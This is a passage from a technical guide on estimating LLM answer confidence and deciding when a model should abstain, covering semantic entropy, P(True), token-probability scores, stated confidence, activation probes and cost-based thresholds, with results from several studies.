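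When a provider does not reveal token probabilities, the developer can use each cluster's share of the sampled answers instead. If seven answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is again 0.61. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) divides this count-based entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.27 for the Paris example. Ten samples give only a coarse estimate, because a meaning that the model would produce 5% of the time is absent from about 60% of such batches.

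The margin between meanings is the gap between the shares of the two largest clusters, 0.40 for Paris and Lyon. With more than two clusters, ranking questions by this margin can give a different order from ranking them by the largest share, as it can with a classifier's labels. Semantic entropy can disagree with both. Suppose the model splits its answers evenly between two meanings on one question. On another, it gives one meaning 60% of the time and eight others 5% each. The entropies are 0.69 and 1.50, so the first question looks safer by semantic entropy, although either answer to it is less likely to be correct than the leading answer to the second, if the shares are accurate. Chow's rule requires the share of the cluster that contains the answer the system would show.

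Clustering answers by meaning doesn't suit questions that have several right answers. Asked to name a river in France, a model might answer the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône in turn. All three are right, but they form three clusters, so the entropy is high. Long answers are also hard to compare. When Farquhar and colleagues tested biographies written by GPT-4, they could not simply regenerate each sentence, because one version would describe the person's family and the next their profession. Instead, they split each biography into single factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of the answers to those questions.

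### When entailment gives the wrong clusters

The accuracy of the clusters depends on the judge that forms them. Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge by hand on 300 generated answers from each of two datasets, and it was right about 93% and 95% of the time. But when they raised the temperature to 1.5, which makes the model pick improbable tokens more often, many answers became nonsense and the judge's accuracy fell to 61%. The judge's mistakes can also make the result depend on the order of the answers, since it may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

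Even a perfect judge of entailment would separate some answers that belong together. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this is a flaw in the choice of relation. A developer needs factual equivalence, which means that two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. They tested the usual judges on sets of 1,000 pairs. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1, to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of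 ..." General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, made the opposite error, giving 0.91 to a correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed.

These two failures have opposite effects on abstention. If a judge separates "Paris" from its two longer wordings, the clusters become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The margin falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the entropy rises to 1.09, and a system with a threshold of 0.65 abstains on an answer it should have given. If a judge merges Paris with Lyon, one cluster has all the probability and the entropy is zero, so the system answers with complete confidence whichever city it picked.

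Hoche and colleagues replaced the judge with a small encoder. They collected answers from one model, had a second model mark them right or wrong, and trained the encoder to place two right answers to the same question close together and a right and a wrong answer far apart. Using this encoder in existing methods improved their ranking of answers in 120 of 126 comparisons. The training assumes that all right answers to a question are equivalent. That is reasonable for capitals and birthdays, but for the question about French rivers, the training would lead the encoder to treat the Seine and the Loire as the same answer.

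### Consistent errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a single meaning cluster, a semantic entropy of zero and the largest possible margin. Better clustering cannot help, because the answers do agree. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary between random samples, not errors that a model has learned from its training data.

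Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exclusion matters. They took a model's wrong answers, sampled 15 more answers to each question, and labelled an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Across four models tested on trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54, no better than chance, for self-consistent errors. This drop is largely due to the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. More worrying for a developer, they also found that across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

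Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so each comparison used the same network. Althoubi took eight answers to each problem and computed the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. This probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. It rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller one on four-option science questions. The pattern held when Althoubi kept only the problems on which both modes had made at least two errors.

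Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct, from 37% to 14%. So a developer who switches to a reasoning model should expect fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of them will look like certainty.

Common misconceptions are one source of such errors, because the training text repeats them. On *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for incorrect ones, a difference too small to separate them reliably.

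### Asking whether an answer is true

A different approach is to judge one answer at a time. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) have the model propose an answer, then show it the question with that answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. They read the probability that the model gives to the option "True", which they call P(True).

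This turns free text into a classification problem with two labels. Let $\ell_{\text{True}}$ and $\ell_{\text{False}}$ be the logits of the two options. Terven and colleagues write the score as

$$z = \ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}, \qquad P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here the margin is $z$, the gap between the logits of True and False. Because there are only two options, $z$ ranks answers in the same order as P(True). Terven and colleagues calibrate the score by replacing $z$ with $\alpha z + \beta$, choosing the two constants to fit answers they have already graded. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, a P(True) of 0.8 becomes 0.67.

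The formula leaves out every token other than the two options. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.06, "False" 0.02 and all other tokens 0.92, then P(True) is 0.75. A developer should therefore check that the prompt gets the model to choose between the two.

P(True) avoids several problems with clusters. The wording of the answer matters less because the model judges whether the answer is true instead of computing the probability of having written it. Different answers to the same question, such as the Seine and the Loire, can both be judged true. P(True) also restores a decision boundary, at 0.5.

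A model's own answers tend to be close to that boundary because it generates answers it finds plausible, which makes them harder to sort than answers from elsewhere. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was usually near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Models of every size were also better at judging answers written by smaller models. Performance improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt included five of the model's own sampled answers, one of which was the answer to judge. This gives the model some of the information that clustering uses, since the prompt shows whether the proposed answer differs from the others.

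The more basic difficulty is that the same network writes the answer and judges it. If a model has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it will probably answer Sydney and then judge the answer true. The results from Tan and colleagues fit this. The AUROC of P(True) was 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that varied between samples and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors. This drop was much smaller than the one for semantic entropy, which shows that the model's judgement adds information beyond agreement between samples.

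Using another model as the judge avoids part of the problem, because models often make different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Two models could still share a misconception that is common in the text they both learned from.

### How judging answers limits generating them

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that cannot distinguish valid answers from invalid ones must also generate invalid ones. Their theorem concerns base models, which are trained only to match a large body of text. The simplest version leaves out the question and considers a finite set of plausible strings, split into a set $V$ of valid strings and a set $E$ of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The base model gives string $x$ the probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and its error rate, err, is the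 total probability it gives to the strings in $E$.

The theorem compares this error rate with performance on a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples are valid strings drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn from $E$ with equal probability. The base model itself acts as the classifier: it accepts a string as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of examples it classifies wrongly, then

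$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term measures a form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings it accepts and the total the training distribution gives to those strings.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The classifier accepts an invalid string only if the model generates that string with probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors it accepts is no larger than the model's probability of generating one of them. When the classifier rejects valid strings, the training distribution gives the rejected region some probability, and the model must match that probability to within $\delta$. Valid strings in the region can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability, because each has at most $1/|E|$, and the rest must go to errors.

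Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Of these dates, 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is below that, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It gets all the invalid examples right and all the valid ones wrong, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 50%. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is 2/364, and $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

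Suppose the model always answers "I don't know", although the training text always gives the date. It makes no errors, but it gives all its probability to a string that never follows that question in the training text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound no longer requires any errors. Under the theorem, then, a model can avoid errors by abstaining, but it no longer matches its training text. Base models rarely do this. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ were not zero, the model could lower its training loss by scaling the probabilities of the accepted strings up or down, so ordinary training pushes $\delta$ towards zero. Later training may change this, and they attribute the guessing that persists at that stage mainly to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

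The version with questions has the same form, but replaces $|V|/|E|$ with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of invalid ones. The bound is useful only when errors greatly outnumber valid answers. For a true-or-false question with one of each, the fraction is 1 and the bound is trivial, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. They also assume that the training text contains no errors, and they expect higher error rates when it does.

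For facts that follow no pattern, they derive a more concrete estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, apart from small correction terms. This result assumes that each fact can be written only one way, which is the case when the question specifies a date format. They expect more errors when a fact can be worded in several ways.

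The classifier in the theorem is a threshold on string probability. P(True) is another classifier for the same task, but the theorem does not establish how accurate it is. A low misclassification rate also does not guarantee few errors, because the inequality gives only a lower bound on the error rate. The birthday example shows that abstaining well can be easier than judging validity. The model cannot pick out the right date from 365, but Chow's rule still abstains because no date has a probability above 0.3%.

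### "I don't know" as an option

The remaining approach lets the model choose between answering and abstaining. In a multiple-choice test, the developer adds an option such as "Unknown". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) adds it as a fifth option after four answers. The margin is then the score of the best answer minus the score of that option, and the decision boundary is where the two scores are equal. With free text, the developer first has to group answers and abstentions by meaning, because the model can abstain in different words, such as "I'm not sure" or "I have no information about that".

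The zero point of this margin has no clear meaning, although the margin looks like the most natural one for the purpose. Chow's rule compares the probability of the best answer with a fixed threshold that depends on the penalty for abstaining, whereas the probability that a base model gives to "I don't know" depends on how often people write it after similar questions. Kalai and colleagues include this in their model of birthdays, in which the training text gives the correct answer to a question some of the time and "I don't know" the rest of the time. A base model that matches such text will abstain at the same rate as the text, regardless of the penalty for a mistake or how accurately it can give the date.

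The format of the question also shifts the balance. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse. Their largest model chose the new option too rarely, even after seeing examples. (That option claims that the listed answers are wrong, which is a stronger statement than not knowing.)

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes the opposite bias. On FLD, a test of formal deduction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was wrong on 21.6% of questions when it had to answer, but chose "Unknown" for 42.4% when given that option. On LogiQA, a set of logic exam questions, it was wrong more often, on 26.6%, but chose "Unknown" for only 3.6%. The tendency to abstain persisted when the option was a synonym or a random word, so the presence of an extra option explains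 at least part of it. A developer could correct a constant bias by adding a constant to the margin, but the same correction would not work for both tests, because it would have to make abstention less likely on FLD and more likely on LogiQA.

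## Choosing a confidence signal

Once the developer has decided which answers count as the same, the system needs a confidence score for each answer it produces. The choice of score depends partly on how much access the developer has to the model. Anyone who can send a question to a model can also prompt it to rate its confidence, or send the question ten times and compare the answers. Scores based on token probabilities require a provider that reveals those probabilities, and scores based on activations usually require the developer to run the model. The scores also differ in how much computation they need and how well they rank right answers above wrong ones.

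### Averages over the answer's tokens

The cheapest scores reuse probabilities that the model computes anyway. Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$. Let $p_t(y_t)$ be the probability of the token at position $t$, and let $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ be the two highest probabilities at that position. The average log-probability and the average top-two gap are

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\bigr).$$

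Neither the average log-probability nor the margin requires extra generation. The average log-probability uses only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, while the margin also requires the log-probability of the runner-up for each token. Providers don't always supply the runner-up. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested five candidates per token, but GPT-5.4 returned only one.

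Averaging the top-two gap over a sentence can hide doubt about the one token that matters. Suppose a ten-token sentence gives the year of a battle. Nine tokens have a gap of 0.95, but the token that determines the year has a gap of 0.05. The average is 0.86, the same as for a sentence with a gap of 0.86 at every token and no serious doubt anywhere.

The average also depends on the kind of text. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found higher certainty on punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits than on ordinary words in five reasoning models. An answer full of formulas can therefore look more certain than one in prose. Later pieces of a word also scored higher than the first piece, probably because they only complete a word the model has already chosen. Leaving out the later pieces did not consistently improve the ranking.

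As with whole strings, a small gap may reflect only a choice of wording, such as "Paris" against "It's" as the first token.

### Confidence at the first token

For short factual answers, one alternative is to look only at the point where the model commits to a name or a date. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip spaces, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:", and take the 100 most probable tokens at the next position. They rescale these probabilities to sum to one, giving $\tilde p_1$ to $\tilde p_{100}$, and define first-token confidence as

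$$\phi = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{100} \tilde p_i \ln \tilde p_i}{\ln 100}.$$

The fraction is the entropy at that position divided by its maximum, so the score runs from 0, when all 100 tokens are equally likely, to 1. The score is not the probability that the answer is correct. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 and the score is 0.85, even though the model is choosing between two answers at random.

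Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and things, and TriviaQA contains general trivia. To compute the agreement scores, they sampled ten extra answers and measured the share that matched the model's main answer. The table shows the average AUROC across the three models.

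| Signal | Generations per question | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement in the first word | 11 | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence required about one eleventh as much generation as agreement in meaning, which also needs a second model to compare the answers. The AUROC advantage of first-token confidence was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the two signals are better described as equally good. They also overlap heavily, with an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone.

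The method works only if the first token distinguishes the possible answers. A model that gives similar probabilities to George Washington and George Bush could still give "George" a high probability, and so get a high score. The problem is worse for longer answers, because the first token of a biography provides almost no information about a date in its third sentence. Gabriel and Wang make no claims about long answers, and they don't expect the score to catch false answers that the model gives a high probability. They also didn't compare the score with average log-probability or P(True), so it's unclear whether the first token is better than other scores that need little extra generation.

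### Agreement among samples

Agreement is the obvious choice when the developer can see only text. With $N$ sampled answers, it is

$$a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ means the same as } y^*\,],$$

where $y^*$ is the answer the system would show and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With ten samples, agreement can take only eleven values, so a developer cannot use it to set a fine threshold. The cost is also much higher for a reasoning model, because every sample includes its own chain of reasoning.

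How well agreement between samples detects errors depends on the task. Pawar and colleagues found that when the model's answer was wrong, all the samples had the same meaning 39% of the time on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% of the time on summaries of invented financial texts. On the summaries, the model tended to confuse similar names and figures in the same way each time, so agreement could flag almost none of the errors.

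### Confidence stated in words

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 is the simplest method. It adds only a few tokens and works with any model. But it had the lowest average AUROC in Gabriel and Wang's test, and later work helps explain why.

One problem with stated confidence is that models rarely use most of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. Training one of the models with a reward for calibration lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but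 its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the developer asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models to state their confidence as a percentage, to choose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to decide whether to answer or pass. The three measures ranked questions differently, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. The rank correlations were 0.13 between percentage and label, 0.25 between label and decision, and −0.07 between percentage and decision.

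The models earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one and scored 0 for passing, so answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence. In those cases, either the stated confidence was too high or passing was the wrong choice.

The language of a question also affects how often a model hedges. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on the same facts in Arabic and English. When Llama-3.1-8B lacked a fact, 51.5% of its Arabic answers contained a hedge or an admission of ignorance, compared with 5.0% of its English answers. The other four models also hedged more in Arabic.

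A low calibration error can conceal these weaknesses. Ghosh and colleagues compared calibrated stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error, 0.033 against 0.068. But it mostly stayed near the overall accuracy, like the system that gave every answer a confidence of 0.60. To separate the two qualities, they split the Brier score into parts:

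$$\text{Brier} \approx \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar y(1-\bar y).$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each bin. Resolution measures how far each bin's accuracy is from the overall accuracy $\bar y$, and the last term is the same for every signal. Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, 0.064 against 0.032. This outweighed its worse calibration, so its Brier score was lower, 0.147 against 0.171.

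Stated confidence can do better than agreement on some measures. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three signals for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19. But stated confidence had a better (lower) area under the risk-coverage curve than agreement, 0.30 against 0.44. Stated confidence here was the average of ten ratings. With only 50 questions, none of these differences is reliable.

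### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The usual kind is linear. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, after standardisation, the probe's score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where the developer learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from answers already marked right or wrong. Running the probe takes almost no time, so the main costs are obtaining the activations and marking the answers.

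Labelling enough examples to train a probe may not take long. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes on seven question datasets and found that AUROC reached a useful level with about 128 to 256 labelled examples. More complex classifiers added little when the activations were already informative. Transfer was the larger difficulty, because AUROC fell when they tested a probe on a new dataset and fell further when the type of task also changed, for example from trivia to multiple choice. Probes that used compact features, such as the highest token probabilities, lost less AUROC than those that used raw activations. A developer should therefore take the labelled examples from the questions that users will ask.

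A probe can also run before the model writes anything. Aijaz and colleagues collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure, and asked each model about each fact eight times in each language. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right. They then trained probes on the activations at the end of the question to separate known facts from those the model never got right. AUROC was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length and subject popularity each gave an AUROC of 0.60 or less. The test left out facts that the model got right some of the time, which are the hardest to classify, so these figures probably overstate how well the probes would work in practice.

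An early check can save a lot of computation, because reasoning rarely supplies a missing fact. Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-120B wrote about twice as much reasoning on facts they did not know. For every model, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens on these facts came before a wrong answer. That figure is high partly because a fact counts as unknown only when under 25% of the model's answers are right.

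*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) applies a more elaborate activation classifier to a financial company's customer support, where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Using activations from only the 16th layer of Llama 3.1 8B preserved accuracy and reduced latency.

### What probes add to cheaper signals

A probe's high AUROC doesn't show that detecting errors requires activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a classifier from the prompt, the answer's text, the token scores, the agreement among samples and the stated confidence, and then added activations. They used cybersecurity questions and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The activations raised AUROC by about 0.004 when the model had to recall an identifier, such as the code for a type of attack, and by 0.039 for multiple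 choice in the model with the larger gain. The recall task left little room for improvement, since for one model the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The combined classifier needs repeated samples, so a probe could still get similar results with less computation.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason for small gains. In its test, activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. A model's activations must carry its decision to decline, because the model itself makes that decision, but whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent at all.

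Sometimes a model's output logits help separate right answers from wrong ones, but its decision threshold is in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time because the logit for "yes" was always higher than the logit for "no". The gap between the two logits still tended to be larger for valid conclusions. It separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, compared with 0.964 for a trained probe. Moving the threshold on the gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's AUROC advantage over the logit gap was 0.076 in this model and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

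Before training a probe, a developer can check whether the logit gap ranks answers well. If it does, a new threshold may be enough. If only the probe ranks them well, the activations contain information that the output lacks. On a task that required following a long path through a grid, the AUROC was 0.54 for the gap and 0.58 for the probe, so neither signal was of much use.

### Detecting a problem and predicting failure

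A probe learns to predict its training labels, which may not be about whether the answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. They trained a probe to tell the corrupted contexts from the clean ones, and its AUROC was above 0.98 in all five settings (four models, one tested both with and without reasoning). When they used the same probe to predict which corruptions would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one, its AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53.

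The two figures come from different comparisons. Suppose the probe scores every clean problem 0.1 and every corrupted problem 0.9. It then detects corruption perfectly. But if the model recovers from half of the corrupted problems, the recoveries and failures all score 0.9, and the AUROC for predicting failure among them is 0.5. Whether the final answer is wrong depends on what the model does next, such as whether it uses the bad number or works out the step again.

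Models can also give wrong answers to problems that haven't been corrupted. The four models running without extended reasoning solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems. A system that abstained whenever this probe detected corruption would still have shown most of the wrong answers to clean problems.

This probe wasn't trained to predict failure, so activations may still contain information about it. The low accuracy also left few problems that could count as failures under the definition. Still, the average top-two gap predicted failure slightly better than the probe did in the two Llama models, with AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.62. Stated confidence didn't help because it took only two extreme values, which had similar error rates. For abstention, a developer should train and test the probe on whether final answers are correct.

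### Reasoning models

Token scores are similarly ambiguous in long chains of reasoning, where they may identify hard questions without identifying wrong answers. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine right on the first and one right on the second. Every answer to the first question has a confidence of 1, and every answer to the second has a confidence of 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within either question, because all ten answers to a question have the same score.

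Zhou and colleagues measured the two abilities separately on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, using five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their logit gap is the difference between the logits of the most probable and twentieth most probable tokens, rather than the top two, averaged over the whole response. The first column gives the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher average score. The second gives the AUROC among answers to the same question.

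| Signal | Ranking questions | Ranking answers to one question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap, first to twentieth token | 0.740 | 0.615 |
| Entropy over the top 20 tokens | 0.664 | 0.532 |
| Log-probability of the top token | 0.659 | 0.528 |

A system that gives one answer per question can still use a score like the logit gap. When Zhou and colleagues pooled the answers to all questions, the logit gap had an AUROC of 0.799, because 99% of the pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions. The system would mostly decline hard questions, including some it happened to answer correctly. The score is much less useful for a system that generates several answers to the same question and shows the best one.

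The ranking of questions is nearly as good after the first 1,000 tokens as at the end, so a developer could have the model decline a question it is very unlikely to answer correctly before it generates the rest of its reasoning. Information about the particular answer appears mostly near the end. The signal also varied by model, and for GPT-OSS-20B the logit gap scored only 0.668 for ranking questions and 0.529 for ranking answers.

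### Combining token scores with agreement

Pawar and colleagues tested whether token scores can catch errors that agreement misses. They drew ten answers per question on text tasks and compared several ways of using them. A score called TopK uses only token probabilities. If $H_i$ is the average entropy over the returned token candidates in answer $i$, and $\bar\ell_i$ is its average log-probability, then

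$$U_{\text{TopK}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \operatorname{Var}(\bar\ell_1, \dots, \bar\ell_N).$$

When the provider returns only one candidate per token, the entropy is zero and only the variance remains.

CoCoA, an earlier method, multiplies the uncertainty of the answer to be shown, $u(y^*)$, by its average difference in meaning from the samples:

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}} = u(y^*)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1 - s(y^*, y_i)\bigr],$$

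where $s$ is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical meanings. Because the two factors are multiplied, complete agreement makes the uncertainty zero, however improbable the tokens were. A "gated" method avoids this by switching to a classifier of token features when all the samples have the same meaning. A "stacked" method trains one classifier on both kinds of signal for every question. The gated and stacked methods need labelled answers.

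The test covered seven datasets and four models (Llama 3.3 70B and three GPT models, the newest of them GPT-5.4), which gave 26 usable dataset-model combinations. The stacked method was best or tied for best in 11 of them, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, the gated method in three and scores based on meaning alone in one. The best stacked version was within 0.05 AUROC of the leader in 20 of the 26. The stacked method's consistency matters more than the exact ranking, because each dataset had at most 200 questions and the leader's confidence interval overlapped with at least one rival's on every dataset.

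Combining signals did not make errors by GPT-5.4, the newest model, easy to find. The best method's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across the datasets, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for ordinary semantic entropy. Token scores helped with some of the errors on which all the samples agreed, but 21 to 56% of those errors, depending on the dataset, had lower TopK uncertainty than the median question answered without an error. Neither signal does much to reveal an error that is both consistent and confident, so catching one requires outside evidence.

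### Matching the signal to the system

The best signal depends on the model and the questions, so the table lists signals that developers can test first on their own graded answers.

| Access to the model | Length of answer | Budget per question | Likely kind of error | Signal to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Short | One generation | Guesses | Stated confidence, if it ranks the marked answers well |
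| Text only | Short | About ten generations | Guesses that change between samples | Agreement in meaning |
| Token probabilities | Short and factual | One generation | Guesses at a name or date | First-token confidence |
| Top 20 token probabilities | Long reasoning with one final answer | One generation | Questions too hard for the model | Average gap between the first and twentieth tokens |
| Text only | A paragraph or more | Many generations | A few wrong details | Agreement on each claim separately |
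| Token probabilities and marked answers | Short to medium | About ten generations | A mixture of changing and repeated errors | Stacked classifier |
| Activations and a few hundred marked answers | Short | Less than one generation | Facts the model never learned | Probe on the question, before the answer |
| Any | Any | A search or a second model | The same confident error every time | Outside check |

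## Setting the threshold

A confidence signal ranks answers, but the developer still has to decide how much confidence the model needs before it answers. One approach is to assign penalties to wrong answers and to declining, then calculate the probability of being correct above which answering has the lower expected penalty. Another is to set a maximum error rate and use a set of graded answers to find the lowest threshold that meets it.

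### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining scores 0. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. At 0.8, answering gains 0.2 points on average, and at 0.7 it loses 0.2.

With the right choice of rewards, the threshold appears in them directly. If a correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and declining 0, the expected score for answering is

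$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau,$$

so answering pays exactly when $p$ exceeds $\tau$. Dividing these rewards by $1-\tau$ gives the version that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, in which a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake costs $\tau/(1-\tau)$. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.)

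Declining usually has a cost too, because a person has to take over or a customer leaves without an answer. If the rewards are $a$ for a correct answer, $b$ for a wrong one and $d$ for declining, the threshold is

$$\tau = \frac{d - b}{a - b}.$$

If declining carries a penalty of 0.2 points in the first example, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, assign a loss of zero to a correct answer, $C_e$ to a wrong one and $C_r$ to passing the question to a person. The threshold is then $1 - C_r/C_e$, which is Chow's rule with $C_r/C_e$ in place of $c$. The developer only needs to decide how many human reviews are as bad as one wrong answer, without expressing either loss in money. If the number is ten, the threshold is 0.9.

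The formula gives the cheapest threshold only if answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Brom and Weigang tested it on models that identified the purpose of short messages by picking one of several options listed in the request. They measured cost in reviews, so sending every message to a person would cost 1 per message. When a wrong answer cost ten reviews, an open model called Laya cost 0.99 per message at the threshold of 0.9, hardly better than not using the model. Calibration lowered this to 0.79 at the same threshold. When a wrong answer cost 100 reviews, the figures were 3.04 before calibration and 1.28 after, so even the calibrated model was worse than sending everything to a person.

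The developer could instead try many thresholds on graded answers and keep the one with the lowest average loss. This works when errors are common enough to count. For a more accurate version of Laya, with a wrong answer counted as equal to 100 reviews, the tuned threshold depended on a handful of errors. Its average loss on new data was 0.90 per message, compared with 0.59 for the threshold from the formula.

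### Turning a score into a probability

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the conversion to probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}.$$

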